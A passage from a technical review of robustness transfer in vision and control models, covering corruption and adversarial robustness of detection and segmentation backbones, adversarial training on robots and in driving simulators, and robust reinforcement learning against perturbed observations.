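| Segmentation | DeepAug+ | 20.07 | 19.47 | 13.01 | 19.12 |
| Segmentation | Swin-T | 13.57 | 23.50 | 16.42 | 14.28 |

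Both robustness methods helped in every column, even though neither head was trained on corrupted images. Weighting each group by its number of corruptions gives an average drop in detection of about 29% for the standard network, 24% for ANT, 21% for Swin-T and 18% for DeepAug+. The four rank in the same order on ImageNet-C. In segmentation, the standard network again lost about 29% and ANT 20%, while DeepAug+ and Swin-T were nearly level at 18% and 17%.

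The robustness that transferred was fairly specific to the type of corruption. In segmentation, ANT reduced the performance loss caused by noise from 49% to 18%, but left the loss caused by snow, frost, fog and brightness almost unchanged. An engineer who chose ANT for its overall ImageNet-C score would have gained almost nothing in bad weather.

### How fine-tuning erodes robustness

When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the full networks, the order changed. Swin-T now had the smallest drop in both detection and segmentation, by a clear margin over DeepAug+, the most robust of the four on ImageNet-C. The two robustified ResNets still lost less than the standard one, so they kept some of their advantage.

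They also fine-tuned all four on CIFAR-10, where the standard ResNet50 had the smallest drop. This is surprising, since one might expect robustness to transfer most easily to another classification task. Similarity between tasks doesn't seem to preserve the backbone's robustness when fine-tuning can change all its weights.

A further experiment supports the idea that fine-tuning overwrites robust features. Yamada and Otani took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with PRIME, another method of altering training images, and fine-tuned it at three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. Smaller rates gave a smaller relative drop, as expected if the weights stayed closer to their robust starting point. They also gave lower clean scores within the same computing budget and, in detection, lower scores on corrupted images.

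The obvious remedy is to alter the images during fine-tuning as well. They tried this with PRIME, starting from the PRIME backbone in each case:

| Task | Images in fine-tuning | Clean score | Corrupted score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Ordinary | 36.42 | 28.30 | 22.29% |
| Detection | Altered with PRIME | 31.47 | 24.80 | 21.21% |
| Segmentation | Ordinary | 40.64 | 28.56 | 29.73% |
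| Segmentation | Altered with PRIME | 40.91 | 30.56 | 25.31% |

PRIME transferred to segmentation, where it improved every measure, but not to detection. There it reduced the relative drop by about one point but made the detector worse on both clean and corrupted images, a failure that the relative drop alone would have hidden. Yamada and Otani used the settings PRIME's designers chose for ImageNet, except that they removed the geometric distortions, which would have moved objects out of their labelled boxes. PRIME isn't worth using for detection with these settings, though better tuning might change that.

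### Architecture or training recipe

Yamada and Otani conclude that architecture is a stronger source of transferable robustness than altered training images. They reason that fine-tuning can overwrite weights but can't change how the layers are arranged. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of how they trained it. For detection and segmentation, they trained Swin-T with the settings from the paper that introduced Swin, and the ResNets mostly with the defaults of two software libraries, so some of Swin-T's advantage could come from the difference in settings.

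All four networks used the same training settings on CIFAR-10, and Swin-T lost its lead. This doesn't show that the training recipe explains all of that lead, because the settings followed recommendations from experiments on convolutional networks and may have suited a transformer badly. A proper test would train both architectures under several recipes. Four models are enough to show that Swin-T, as people train it in practice, made a more robust detector, but not to explain why.

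### Adversarially trained backbones

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) asked whether adversarial training on ImageNet produces a better starting point for other tasks. Adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, and more accurate ImageNet models usually transfer better, so there was good reason to doubt it. Their ResNet50 scored 75.8% on ImageNet with standard training, but only 62.8% with adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 3.

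They measured budgets mainly with the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an adversary may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. A budget of 3 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each colour value by about 2 steps out of 255, while a budget of 0.1 changes it by less than a tenth of a step.

Across 12 classification datasets, the adversarially trained backbones matched or beat the standard ones. The gains were largest with frozen backbones, where accuracy rose from 81.3% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.1% to 81.2% on CIFAR-100. After full fine-tuning, the gains were much smaller (97.7% to 98.7% on CIFAR-10), and the difference was not significant on several datasets. The best adversarially trained backbone also beat the standard one in object detection on COCO and on the smaller PASCAL VOC benchmark.

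Salman and colleagues chose the best budget separately for each task. For the classification datasets, they chose it using one set of training runs and measured accuracy on another, so the gain isn't just luck from trying many models. The best budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. The researchers suspect that large budgets erase fine detail, which matters less in the CIFAR pictures because they are only 32 pixels wide. When they shrank every dataset's images to that size and enlarged them again, accuracy on the other datasets varied with the budget much as it did on CIFAR.

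They also propose that accuracy and adversarial robustness separately improve transfer. When they held the perturbation budget at 3 and varied the architecture, ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for standard networks. An engineer who ignored the budget and picked the backbone with the best ImageNet accuracy could therefore miss a better one.

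Yamada and Otani took four of the ResNet50s that Salman and colleagues released, with perturbation budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, and fully fine-tuned them for detection and segmentation. The network with a budget of 0.1 was the most robust of the four on ImageNet-C, but after fine-tuning it lost the largest share of its performance under corruption on both COCO and ADE20K.

Yamada and Otani present this as a contrast with the earlier result, and conclude that adversarial training on ImageNet doesn't help robustness transfer. But the two papers measure different things. Salman and colleagues compare the clean performance of adversarially trained backbones with that of a standard one, while Yamada and Otani compare the share of its performance that each adversarially trained backbone loses under corruption. A backbone can score higher on clean images and still lose a larger share of that score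 under a corruption such as fog.

The results are fairly consistent. Among Yamada and Otani's four networks, clean performance on the new tasks fell as the budget grew. The smallest budget therefore gave the best clean detector, but it also gave the largest drop. Salman and colleagues likewise found that small budgets worked best for most of their classification datasets. A backbone adversarially trained with a small budget may suit a clean benchmark but be a poor choice for keeping performance steady in bad weather.

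Yamada and Otani's conclusion also seems stronger than their evidence. The networks with larger budgets had smaller relative drops after fine-tuning, which could mean that some of their robustness transferred, or only that their clean scores were lower to begin with. A budget of 0.1 is so small that the network trained with it is close to an ordinary one (it scores 74.8% on ImageNet), so the four models are best read as a range from almost no adversarial training to a lot of it. Neither paper tests whether the fine-tuned detectors resist adversarial attack, which is the purpose of adversarial training.

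### A survey of 137 models

Comparisons of a few backbones do not show whether the same patterns hold across the many detectors and segmentation networks in use. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tests 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors under adversarial attacks and common corruptions, in 6,139 evaluations. Its main analysis uses each model's worst score on any corruption at the third of five severity levels, rather than the average, so a network that performs well on every corruption except fog still gets a low score.

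Transformers tend to do better than convolutional networks under corruption in classification, and they also did in detection and segmentation. In detection, the one clear exception was ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network that did about as well as the transformers. In segmentation, the InternImage family was the most robust to corruption. The paper lists it among the transformer backbones, but its central operation is a form of convolution. Both cases suggest that robustness may depend as much on how recent a network and its training recipe are as on whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer.

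The selection of models makes this hard to settle. Most of the detectors were ready-made public models, each trained the way its designers chose. The large Swin-L backbone appears only in detectors from 2022 onwards, while most of the ResNet101 detectors date from 2016 to 2021. Three recent designs, DINO, DDQ-DETR and Co-DETR, are available with either a ResNet50 or Swin-L, and they were much less robust to corruption with the ResNet50. But Swin-L is also far larger, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

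Model size helped less than classification research had suggested. Across all the models, the number of parameters was only moderately related to robustness in either task. Yamada and Otani found a more regular pattern within the Swin family, where larger versions generally lost less under corruption. The exception was the 88-million-parameter version, which lost more than the 50-million one when both were trained on the usual ImageNet. It lost less in segmentation when it was pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. Size may therefore help within a family that has enough training data but still be a poor guide to robustness when comparing unrelated designs.

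*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* cites Mask2Former as evidence that a smaller model can be more robust, because it resisted attack better than the much larger InternImage. But according to an appendix, the benchmark's two segmentation attacks don't work on Mask2Former without substantial changes, so it faced only a generic attack. Under a longer attack with a smaller budget, Mask2Former's mIoU fell to 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for a small model from another family, SegFormer. The paper concludes in the appendix that Mask2Former is harder to attack rather than more robust, so an unusually good score may only reflect a poorly suited attack.

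Clean performance seemed to correlate strongly with performance under attack in segmentation, but the paper found at most a weak correlation in detection. However, the strong correlation came from attacks with an ℓ₂ budget, and the benchmark attacked detectors only with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255. That same ℓ∞ budget reduced the performance of almost every segmentation model to near zero, so the scores varied too little to show a correlation. The difference between detection and segmentation may therefore come from the attacks and have little to do with the tasks. Attacking the detectors with an ℓ₂ budget would be the natural next experiment.

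Clean performance was a better predictor of robustness to corruption. Detectors with better clean scores also did clearly better on their worst corruption, and segmentation models showed a similar but less regular pattern. The relationship between robustness to attack and robustness to corruption was weak in segmentation and absent in detection, which agrees with what Taori and colleagues found for adversarial and natural changes in classification.

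Even within segmentation, corruption results differed between datasets. Although models kept nearly the same order of clean performance on ADE20K and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries, their worst-case scores under corruption correlated only weakly between the two. So an engineer can't safely assume that a corruption ranking from household photographs will hold for street scenes, even when the task, networks and corruptions stay the same.

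Detectors can also keep their ranking when their performance drops sharply. The benchmark tested detectors on a second set of corruptions that use the estimated depth of the scene, so that fog thickens with distance. Average scores on the flat and depth-based corruptions correlated strongly, but the detectors failed almost completely on some of the depth-based ones, including fog and motion blur.

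Adversarial training helped in segmentation when researchers applied it to the segmentation task itself. Under a strong attack, the mIoU of an undefended PSPNet network fell from 76.9% to 0.13%. Two adversarially trained versions scored 17% and 23% under attack, and lost only one or two points on clean images. The training method transfers to segmentation, although the attack still removes most of the network's performance.

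### Artificial and real bad weather

Segmentation also allows a direct test of whether results in artificial weather predict results in real weather. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports a strong correlation between the two in its appendix, and Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) give the figures in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took networks trained on Cityscapes, whose pictures show ordinary weather, and tested each on Cityscapes images with the 15 artificial corruptions applied and on ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

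The correlation between average mIoU on the artificial corruptions and mIoU on the real conditions was 0.759. For matching conditions it varied widely:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The overall figure is much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found in classification. Taori and colleagues first subtracted the effect of ordinary accuracy, while Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, which probably explains most of the difference.

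Clean performance could account for a little of the 0.759 or for nearly all of it. The partial correlation measures what remains between two scores after removing their shared dependence on a third quantity, here clean performance. If clean performance has the same correlation r with both scores, it is:

$$r_{\text{partial}}=\frac{0.759-r^2}{1-r^2}$$

The remaining correlation is 0.53 if r = 0.7, which would still be useful evidence, but only 0.13 if r = 0.85. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report r, so their result doesn't show that an engineer could learn anything from artificial corruptions that they couldn't learn from clean images.

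The choice of models may also have affected the correlation. The segmentation networks ranged from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), and correlations tend to be higher when models vary widely in quality.

Another, more encouraging explanation is that ACDC contains the conditions that some of the corruptions imitate, whereas the classification study had no real fog among its natural changes. Artificial snow could reasonably predict real snow better than it predicts a change of photographer, and the figure of 0.867 fits this. However, if resemblance were the main cause, artificial fog should predict real fog best, but frost predicted it considerably better. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost may work because it lays a semi-transparent picture over the image, which could affect a network much as fog does.

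The fog figure of 0.349 is uncertain. If each of the 26 combinations of backbone and architecture on Cityscapes is counted once, the usual 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 0.65. Still, Agnihotri and colleagues go too far when they conclude that researchers no longer need to collect images in real conditions. Their average may be good enough for discarding weak networks early, but a carmaker who wants the best network for fog would do better to collect real images of fog.

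## Adversarial training in robots, driving simulators and reinforcement learning

Adversarial training made segmentation networks harder to attack and lowered their scores on clean images by only a point or two. The same defence could do more harm in a robot, because a robot acts on its predictions and a wrong one can start a motor. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested adversarial training on a physical robot and found that networks with ordinary training controlled the robot best.

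### A robot that obeys gestures

The robot has four wheels, a camera and a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances to nearby objects with lasers. A person switches it on with a gesture, and it follows them from about a metre away until another gesture switches it off. Two neural networks, both trained on labelled examples, control the robot. The vision network, a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, sorts camera images into "enable", "disable" and "idle". The follow network turns each scan of 541 distances into one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "forward".

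Lechner and colleagues trained the vision network adversarially with the fast gradient sign method, which computes a perturbation in one step:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and the method moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes far less computation than projected gradient descent but usually finds weaker attacks. The researchers then tested the robot in seven scenarios, including one in direct sunlight and one with the operator in a surgical mask. They counted the misread gestures that wrongly changed the robot's operating mode.

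| Budget | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on clean validation images | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

For the follow network, they wanted a guarantee that the robot would never drive forward into an object right in front of it. They generalised adversarial training by replacing the small neighbourhood around each training input with any region of inputs that the designer wants to protect:

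$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_j}L(\theta,x,z_j)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on n training examples. In the second, D_j is one of k protected regions, z_j is the required output there (any command except a forward one), and λ sets the term's weight. They bounded the maximum using interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values to compute an upper limit on the loss in a region. When this limit is low enough, the network is guaranteed to give the required output for every scan in the region. An ordinary attack can't provide this guarantee because it may miss a counterexample.

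Level 1 of the guarantee covers scans in which three neighbouring rays read less than 20 cm and all other rays read at most 3 m. Level 2 requires only one ray to read less than 20 cm. Level 3 also raises the limit for the other rays to 4 m.

| Guarantee | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
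| Level 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network that passed every scenario was the only one without a guarantee. The researchers altered a scan so that this network commanded "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead.

### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

Lechner and colleagues argue that adversarial training changes both the number and the kinds of errors a robot makes. In a transient error, the network is badly wrong on one input but right on all nearby inputs. For example, a robot might twitch for a single camera frame. A systematic error affects every input, as when a car always steers slightly to the left. A conditional error occurs only in one type of situation, such as narrow hallways.

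Their theorem states that, after this kind of training, the average loss inside the protected regions is no higher than the average loss outside them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\mid x\in\textstyle\bigcup_j D_j\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\mid x\notin\textstyle\bigcup_j D_j\big]$$

The proof starts from the algorithm's stopping rule, which requires the worst loss in every protected region to be at most a threshold δ, so the average loss inside these regions is also at most δ. The theorem assumes that the training loss is at least δ and that the loss on new data is at least as high as the training loss, so the average loss outside the regions is at least δ. It also assumes that the required outputs never contradict the training data.

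The assumptions therefore already contain most of the conclusion. The inequality also doesn't compare the network with an ordinary one, and someone choosing between them needs that comparison. To argue that the training creates new errors outside the regions, the researchers also assume that a network's performance on one input doesn't depend on inputs far away from it, and that retraining a network doesn't introduce errors by itself. The theorem doesn't estimate how large the new errors will be, so the case against adversarial training depends on the experiments.

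The LiDAR results fit the idea of conditional errors quite well. The stricter networks failed in every scenario where the level 1 network failed, and the failures at levels 1 and 2 happened only while the robot was moving forward, close to the protected regions. The gesture results are harder to interpret. The 18 misread gestures were spread over all seven scenarios, which the researchers take as a sign of transient errors, but a network with 72% accuracy would probably make mistakes in every scenario anyway.

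### Did the method fail, or the training?

At a budget of 1, adversarial training did not increase the number of gestures the robot misread. It may still have raised the underlying error rate, since the usual 95% interval around a count of 2 runs from about 0.2 to 7. The case against adversarial training of the vision network therefore depends on the network with a budget of 2.

That network barely learned its task. It labelled 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly. A network that always output "idle" would have scored about 45%, with or without the attack, because 905 of the 2,029 images in the dataset are idle. A likely reason is that the researchers retrained only the last few layers, to avoid overfitting. The earlier layers kept their features from ordinary ImageNet training, and if small pixel changes disturb those features, the last layers may be unable to correct for this.

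The LiDAR networks are better evidence that the defence itself reduces performance. At levels 1 and 2 they fitted the training data about as well as the ordinary network did, yet they lost 8 and 11 points of validation accuracy and failed in two and three scenarios, respectively. The collapse at level 3 is weaker evidence. Levels 2 and 3 both forbid driving forward with an object within 20 cm, and differ only in how far the other rays may reach. Interval bounds can overestimate the true worst case, and they get looser as the ranges get wider, so some of the drop from four successful scenarios at level 2 to none at level 3 may come from how the guarantee was computed. A few lines of ordinary code could block the forward command whenever a front ray reads less than 20 cm. Comparing the networks with that rule would have shown whether the guarantee needed special training.

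The experiment, which used one robot and seven scenarios, shows that adversarial training can ruin a working controller. It provides much less evidence about how often that happens or whether better training would prevent it.

### Simulated driving in familiar and unfamiliar seasons

Lechner and colleagues addressed the second question in their 2022 follow-up by testing improvements that had reduced the accuracy lost to adversarial training in image classification. They trained 435 networks on three tasks: driving in a simulator, recognizing gestures and following LiDAR scans.

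The driving networks predict the curvature of the road from a camera image. The baseline was a convolutional network with 440,000 parameters. The researchers compared it with a larger convolutional network (7.7 million), a vision transformer (2 million), and two copies of the baseline trained differently. They trained each design at budgets from 0 to 8, using a version of the fast gradient sign method that takes several smaller steps, and ran 400 simulated drives for each combination of design and budget. The summer and winter drives resembled the training data, while the autumn and night drives tested conditions absent from it. The table gives the number of drives out of 100 in which the car left the road.

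| Condition | Network | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Summer | Larger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Summer | Transformer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Winter | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 51 |
| Winter | Larger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Winter | Transformer | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Autumn | Baseline | 1 | 30 | 40 | 61 | 85 |
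| Autumn | Larger | 1 | 14 | 42 | 67 | 86 |
| Autumn | Transformer | 0 | 43 | 65 | 74 | 78 |
| Night | Baseline | 36 | 78 | 78 | 93 | 87 |
| Night | Larger | 52 | 90 | 88 | 87 | 94 |
| Night | Transformer | 68 | 69 | 80 | 81 | 64 |

The autumn results are the strongest evidence against adversarial training. Training with a budget of 1 caused no crashes in summer, so tests in familiar conditions alone would have shown no harm. In autumn, it raised the number of crashes from 1 to 30 for the baseline and from 0 to 43 for the transformer. Training against tiny worst-case changes made these networks worse at coping with an ordinary change of season. Similarly, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers labelled fewer of the difficult video frames correctly than ordinary ones did.

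The night results are less informative because the ordinary networks already crashed in 36 to 68 of 100 drives. Each number in the table also comes from a single trained network (45 in all, from five designs at nine budgets), so small differences may be due to chance in training. The autumn effect is too consistent to be due to chance, since crashes rose by at least 13 per 100 drives in all five designs when the budget rose from 0 to 1.

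Nobody attacked the cars during these drives, so the experiment measures how much the defence worsens driving, but not how many crashes it would prevent if someone tampered with the camera images. A carmaker that expected such attacks would need both numbers.

The improvements from image classification helped mainly in familiar conditions. In winter at a budget of 8, the larger network reduced crashes from 51 to 20 and the transformer reduced them to 5, but in autumn all three networks crashed in most drives. Earlier work had found that smooth activation functions, which replace the sharp bend in a network's basic unit with a curve, make classifiers more robust at about the same clean accuracy. In summer at a budget of 8, however, the baseline crashed 77 times with a smooth activation function and 12 times with its original one.

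### Better training on the gesture task

For the gesture task, Lechner and colleagues now retrained all the layers. They also photographed new gestures at a different time and place, because the original validation images came from the same sessions as the training images and might have been too easy. The table shows clean accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

| Network | Images | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
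|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Original validation | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 96.8% |
| ResNet50 | New | 93.5% | 86.1% | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| ViT-Large | Original validation | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| ViT-Large | New | 85.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% | 71.0% |

The original ResNet50 had 71.9% validation accuracy at a budget of 2, and this one has 98.7%. Most of the loss in the first study therefore came from how the network was trained, and the 18 misread gestures are weak evidence about adversarial training done well. Adversarial training still lowers accuracy when conditions change, as it did in the driving task. The ResNet50 loses 17.5 points between budgets 0 and 2 on the new images, but less than one point on the original images.

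ViT-Large, a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, is an exception because adversarial training at budgets of 1 and 2 slightly raised its accuracy on the new images. At a budget of 2, it also got 97.6% of the validation images right under an attack of the same size, compared with 74.7% after ordinary training. The best ordinarily trained network, a much smaller transformer, was about 4 points more accurate on the new images (94.1%), but its accuracy under that attack was only 50.4%. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the side effects of adversarial training still outweigh the improvements by an order of magnitude. That is fair for the driving task, but someone who expects attacks on a gesture reader could well accept a 4-point loss for this much protection.

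High accuracy under attack can also be a sign of failure. At budgets of 4 and 8, the ResNet101 scored about 44% on the validation images, with or without an attack, and about 42% on the new images. These figures are close to the share of idle images in each set, so the network probably labelled every image "idle". No attack can change the output of such a network, and under the strongest attack it scored 44%, compared with 4% for an ordinary ResNet101.

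The LiDAR task offers a rough test of the theory that robustness needs large networks. According to the theoretical work that Lechner and colleagues cite, fitting n examples with d numbers each takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes at least n × d. For 2,705 scans of 541 distances, that is about 1.5 million. The researchers trained networks with 0.36, 1.4, 3.2 and 5.7 million parameters, two below this minimum and two above it. At level 1 of the guarantee, their validation accuracy was 75.1%, 78.6%, 77.4% and 78.7%. None reached the 80% that the robot seemed to need for acceptable behaviour, while ordinary training gave 83% to 85% at every size. These results don't refute the theory, which gives only a minimum, but they show that exceeding the minimum wasn't enough for acceptable accuracy on this task.

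### When an agent observes a false state

The robot and the simulated car learned from labelled examples, much as a classifier does. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, and the agent chooses an action a with probability π(a|s), where π is its policy. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a), and the agent receives a reward R(s,a,s′).

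*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models attacks on an agent's observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary shows the agent a false state ŝ in place of the true state s, chosen from a permitted set B(s), such as all states within a perturbation budget. The agent acts on the false state, but the environment continues from the true one. For instance, a car with a slightly wrong GPS reading may plan a route that would be safe from the reported position but leads into a wall from its real one.

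The value of a policy is the total reward that it can expect from a given state. Against the strongest adversary, it satisfies:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big]$$

The false state ŝ appears only in the policy, and everything else depends on the true state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The right-hand side includes the worst-case value of the next state, so the strongest adversary accounts for later steps. It may choose a perturbation that does not reduce the agent's reward immediately but makes the agent fall ten steps later, whereas an attack on an image classifier has no later steps to affect.

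An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that with the adversary, a random policy can beat every deterministic one, and sometimes no single policy is best in all states. In their three-state example, the adversary can make the ordinarily optimal policy choose the wrong action every time, so that it earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random still earns some.

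In image classification, adversarial training has a correct answer to teach, because a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. But in reinforcement learning, if an adversary can make two states that require opposite actions look the same, no single action is correct for both.

### Why copied adversarial training failed

The obvious way to copy adversarial training is to attack the agent's observations while it learns. Zhang and colleagues tried this on simulated robots that learn to hop or walk. They used PPO, a common learning algorithm, and attacked either half or all of the training steps. They also tested a method of their own, described below. They then attacked each trained agent in five ways. The table gives the average reward without an attack, followed by the reward under the most damaging one.

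| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 / 733 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Half the steps attacked | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| All steps attacked | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| Policy regulariser | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Adversarial training left the agents almost unable to move, even without an attack. Results with another algorithm, DDPG, were less extreme but still poor. Attacking at every training step lowered the reward under attack in four of five tasks.

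The missing labels probably explain much of this. A classifier that mislabels an attacked image is still given the correct label, but an agent that falls over at once under attack earns almost no reward and gets no information about which action would have been better. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, describe this problem in the cooking game Overcooked, where the perturbation is a misplaced object, such as an onion on a counter. An agent that earns no reward in the altered kitchen can't learn from playing in it. Wang and Liu therefore first use supervised learning to train the agent to act in the altered kitchen roughly as it did in the original, then switch to reinforcement learning. They report that this greatly improved robustness and also raised rewards in the unaltered game.

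The adversarial training in the PPO experiments also used a flawed attack, which searched for the false state with the lowest estimated value. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is the wrong target, because the value of being in the false state isn't the value of acting on it in the true one. A better attack might have produced more robust agents, but the choice of attack can't easily explain why the agents did so badly even when they weren't attacked. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) pursues a better attack by alternating between training the agent and training an adversary against it. Adversarial training may therefore still be useful in reinforcement learning if researchers design it for sequences of actions.

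### Penalising changes in behaviour

Instead of attacking the agent during training, Zhang and colleagues penalise it for changing its behaviour when its observation changes slightly. The idea comes from a bound on how much an adversary can cost a policy:

$$\max_{s}\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

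$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

V(s) is the policy's value without an adversary. D_TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the action probabilities change when the agent observes ŝ instead of s, and ranges from 0 (no change) to 1. If the agent would act almost the same way on every permitted false observation, the adversary can do little to lower the policy's value.

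As a guarantee, the bound is very weak. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no policy can lose more than 200 times that reward in total. The bound therefore says something only if the action probabilities move by less than about 1%. Its main use is to show what training should reduce. For PPO, where the policy draws each action from a normal distribution, the penalty is:

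$$\frac12\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

Here μ(s) is the average action in state s, and Σ contains the variances of the actions. Training adds this penalty to the usual objective and is otherwise unchanged, so the agent can still earn rewards and learn from them.

The regularised agents did much better under attack, especially in Humanoid, where they kept 92% of their reward and the ordinary agents kept 17%. Without an attack, they did about as well as the ordinary agents in Hopper and Walker2d, and earned about 26% more reward in Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per method in each of these tasks. Most of the regularised agents were consistently better under attack, so the gain isn't due to one lucky run. This is stronger evidence than the driving study offers for any single network.

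The method also worked on Atari games, where the agent sees the screen and the adversary may change each pixel by 1 step out of 255. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, this perturbation lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21 to −21. An adversarially trained agent scored 10 without an attack and −21 with one, while the regularised agent scored 21 in both cases.

Keeping a network's output stable under attack therefore carried over from classification to control, although training on attacked inputs did not. The penalty closely resembles TRADES, a variant of adversarial training for classifiers that compares a network's output on an attacked image with its output on the original, instead of with the label. Zhang and colleagues note the similarity to classification in Atari, where the agent chooses among a few buttons and its preferred button takes the place of the correct label.

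The choice of attack made a large difference to the results. In Walker2d, an attack based on the value estimates learned during training barely affected the ordinary agent, whose reward stayed at about 4,590. Zhang and colleagues then trained a new estimate of how good each action was, made it less sensitive to small changes in the action, and used it in a second attack, which reduced the reward to 914. If they had used only the first attack, they would have concluded that the ordinary agent was robust.

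### Disturbances beyond false observations

An agent that copes with false observations can still fail because its motors don't carry out a command exactly, or because its body or surroundings differ from those in training. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 60 tasks that includes all of these disturbances. At each step, it can alter the observation before the agent receives it, the action before it takes effect, or the world itself. The state-adversarial process is the special case in which only the observation changes and an adversary picks the change.

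The disturbances can be random or adversarial. The benchmark can also lengthen a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5, change the wind or friction, or add a second robot arm that obstructs the first. In one version, a large language model selects the disturbance based on the task, the current state and the reward.

Gu and colleagues tested standard algorithms and ones designed for robustness, safety or multiple agents. These often fell short in difficult tasks, even when only one part of the process was disturbed. They attribute this partly to researchers usually developing robust agents for one type of disturbance, in environments built for a single paper. Wang and Liu similarly found that existing robust training methods, mostly designed for small changes to the observation, did not seem suitable for handling their misplaced onions. So even within reinforcement learning, an engineer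 can't assume that an agent trained for noisy sensors will cope with a moved object.

### Reinforcement learning as a defence for image classifiers

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) examines transfer in the opposite direction, namely whether reinforcement learning makes image classifiers more robust. It treats the image as the state and the predicted class as the action. The classifier receives a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 for any other, and it explores by picking a class at random half the time.

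This is closer to ordinary training than it sounds. The classifier learns only when it tries the right class, so on average the update for each image is the ordinary supervised update multiplied by the probability of trying that class. With ten classes and half the choices random, this probability is between 5% and 55%. The updates are noisier than usual and give less weight to images that the classifier gets badly wrong. As in ordinary training, the classifier's answer never affects what it sees next, because there is only one step.

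On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network correctly classified 5.0% of images attacked with projected gradient descent after supervised training and 55.8% after reinforcement learning, while its clean accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 88.5%. But the perturbation budget was very large, enough to change every colour value by about 32 steps out of 255 if spread evenly over the image. High accuracy under such a strong attack is a reason to suspect that the attack isn't working properly.

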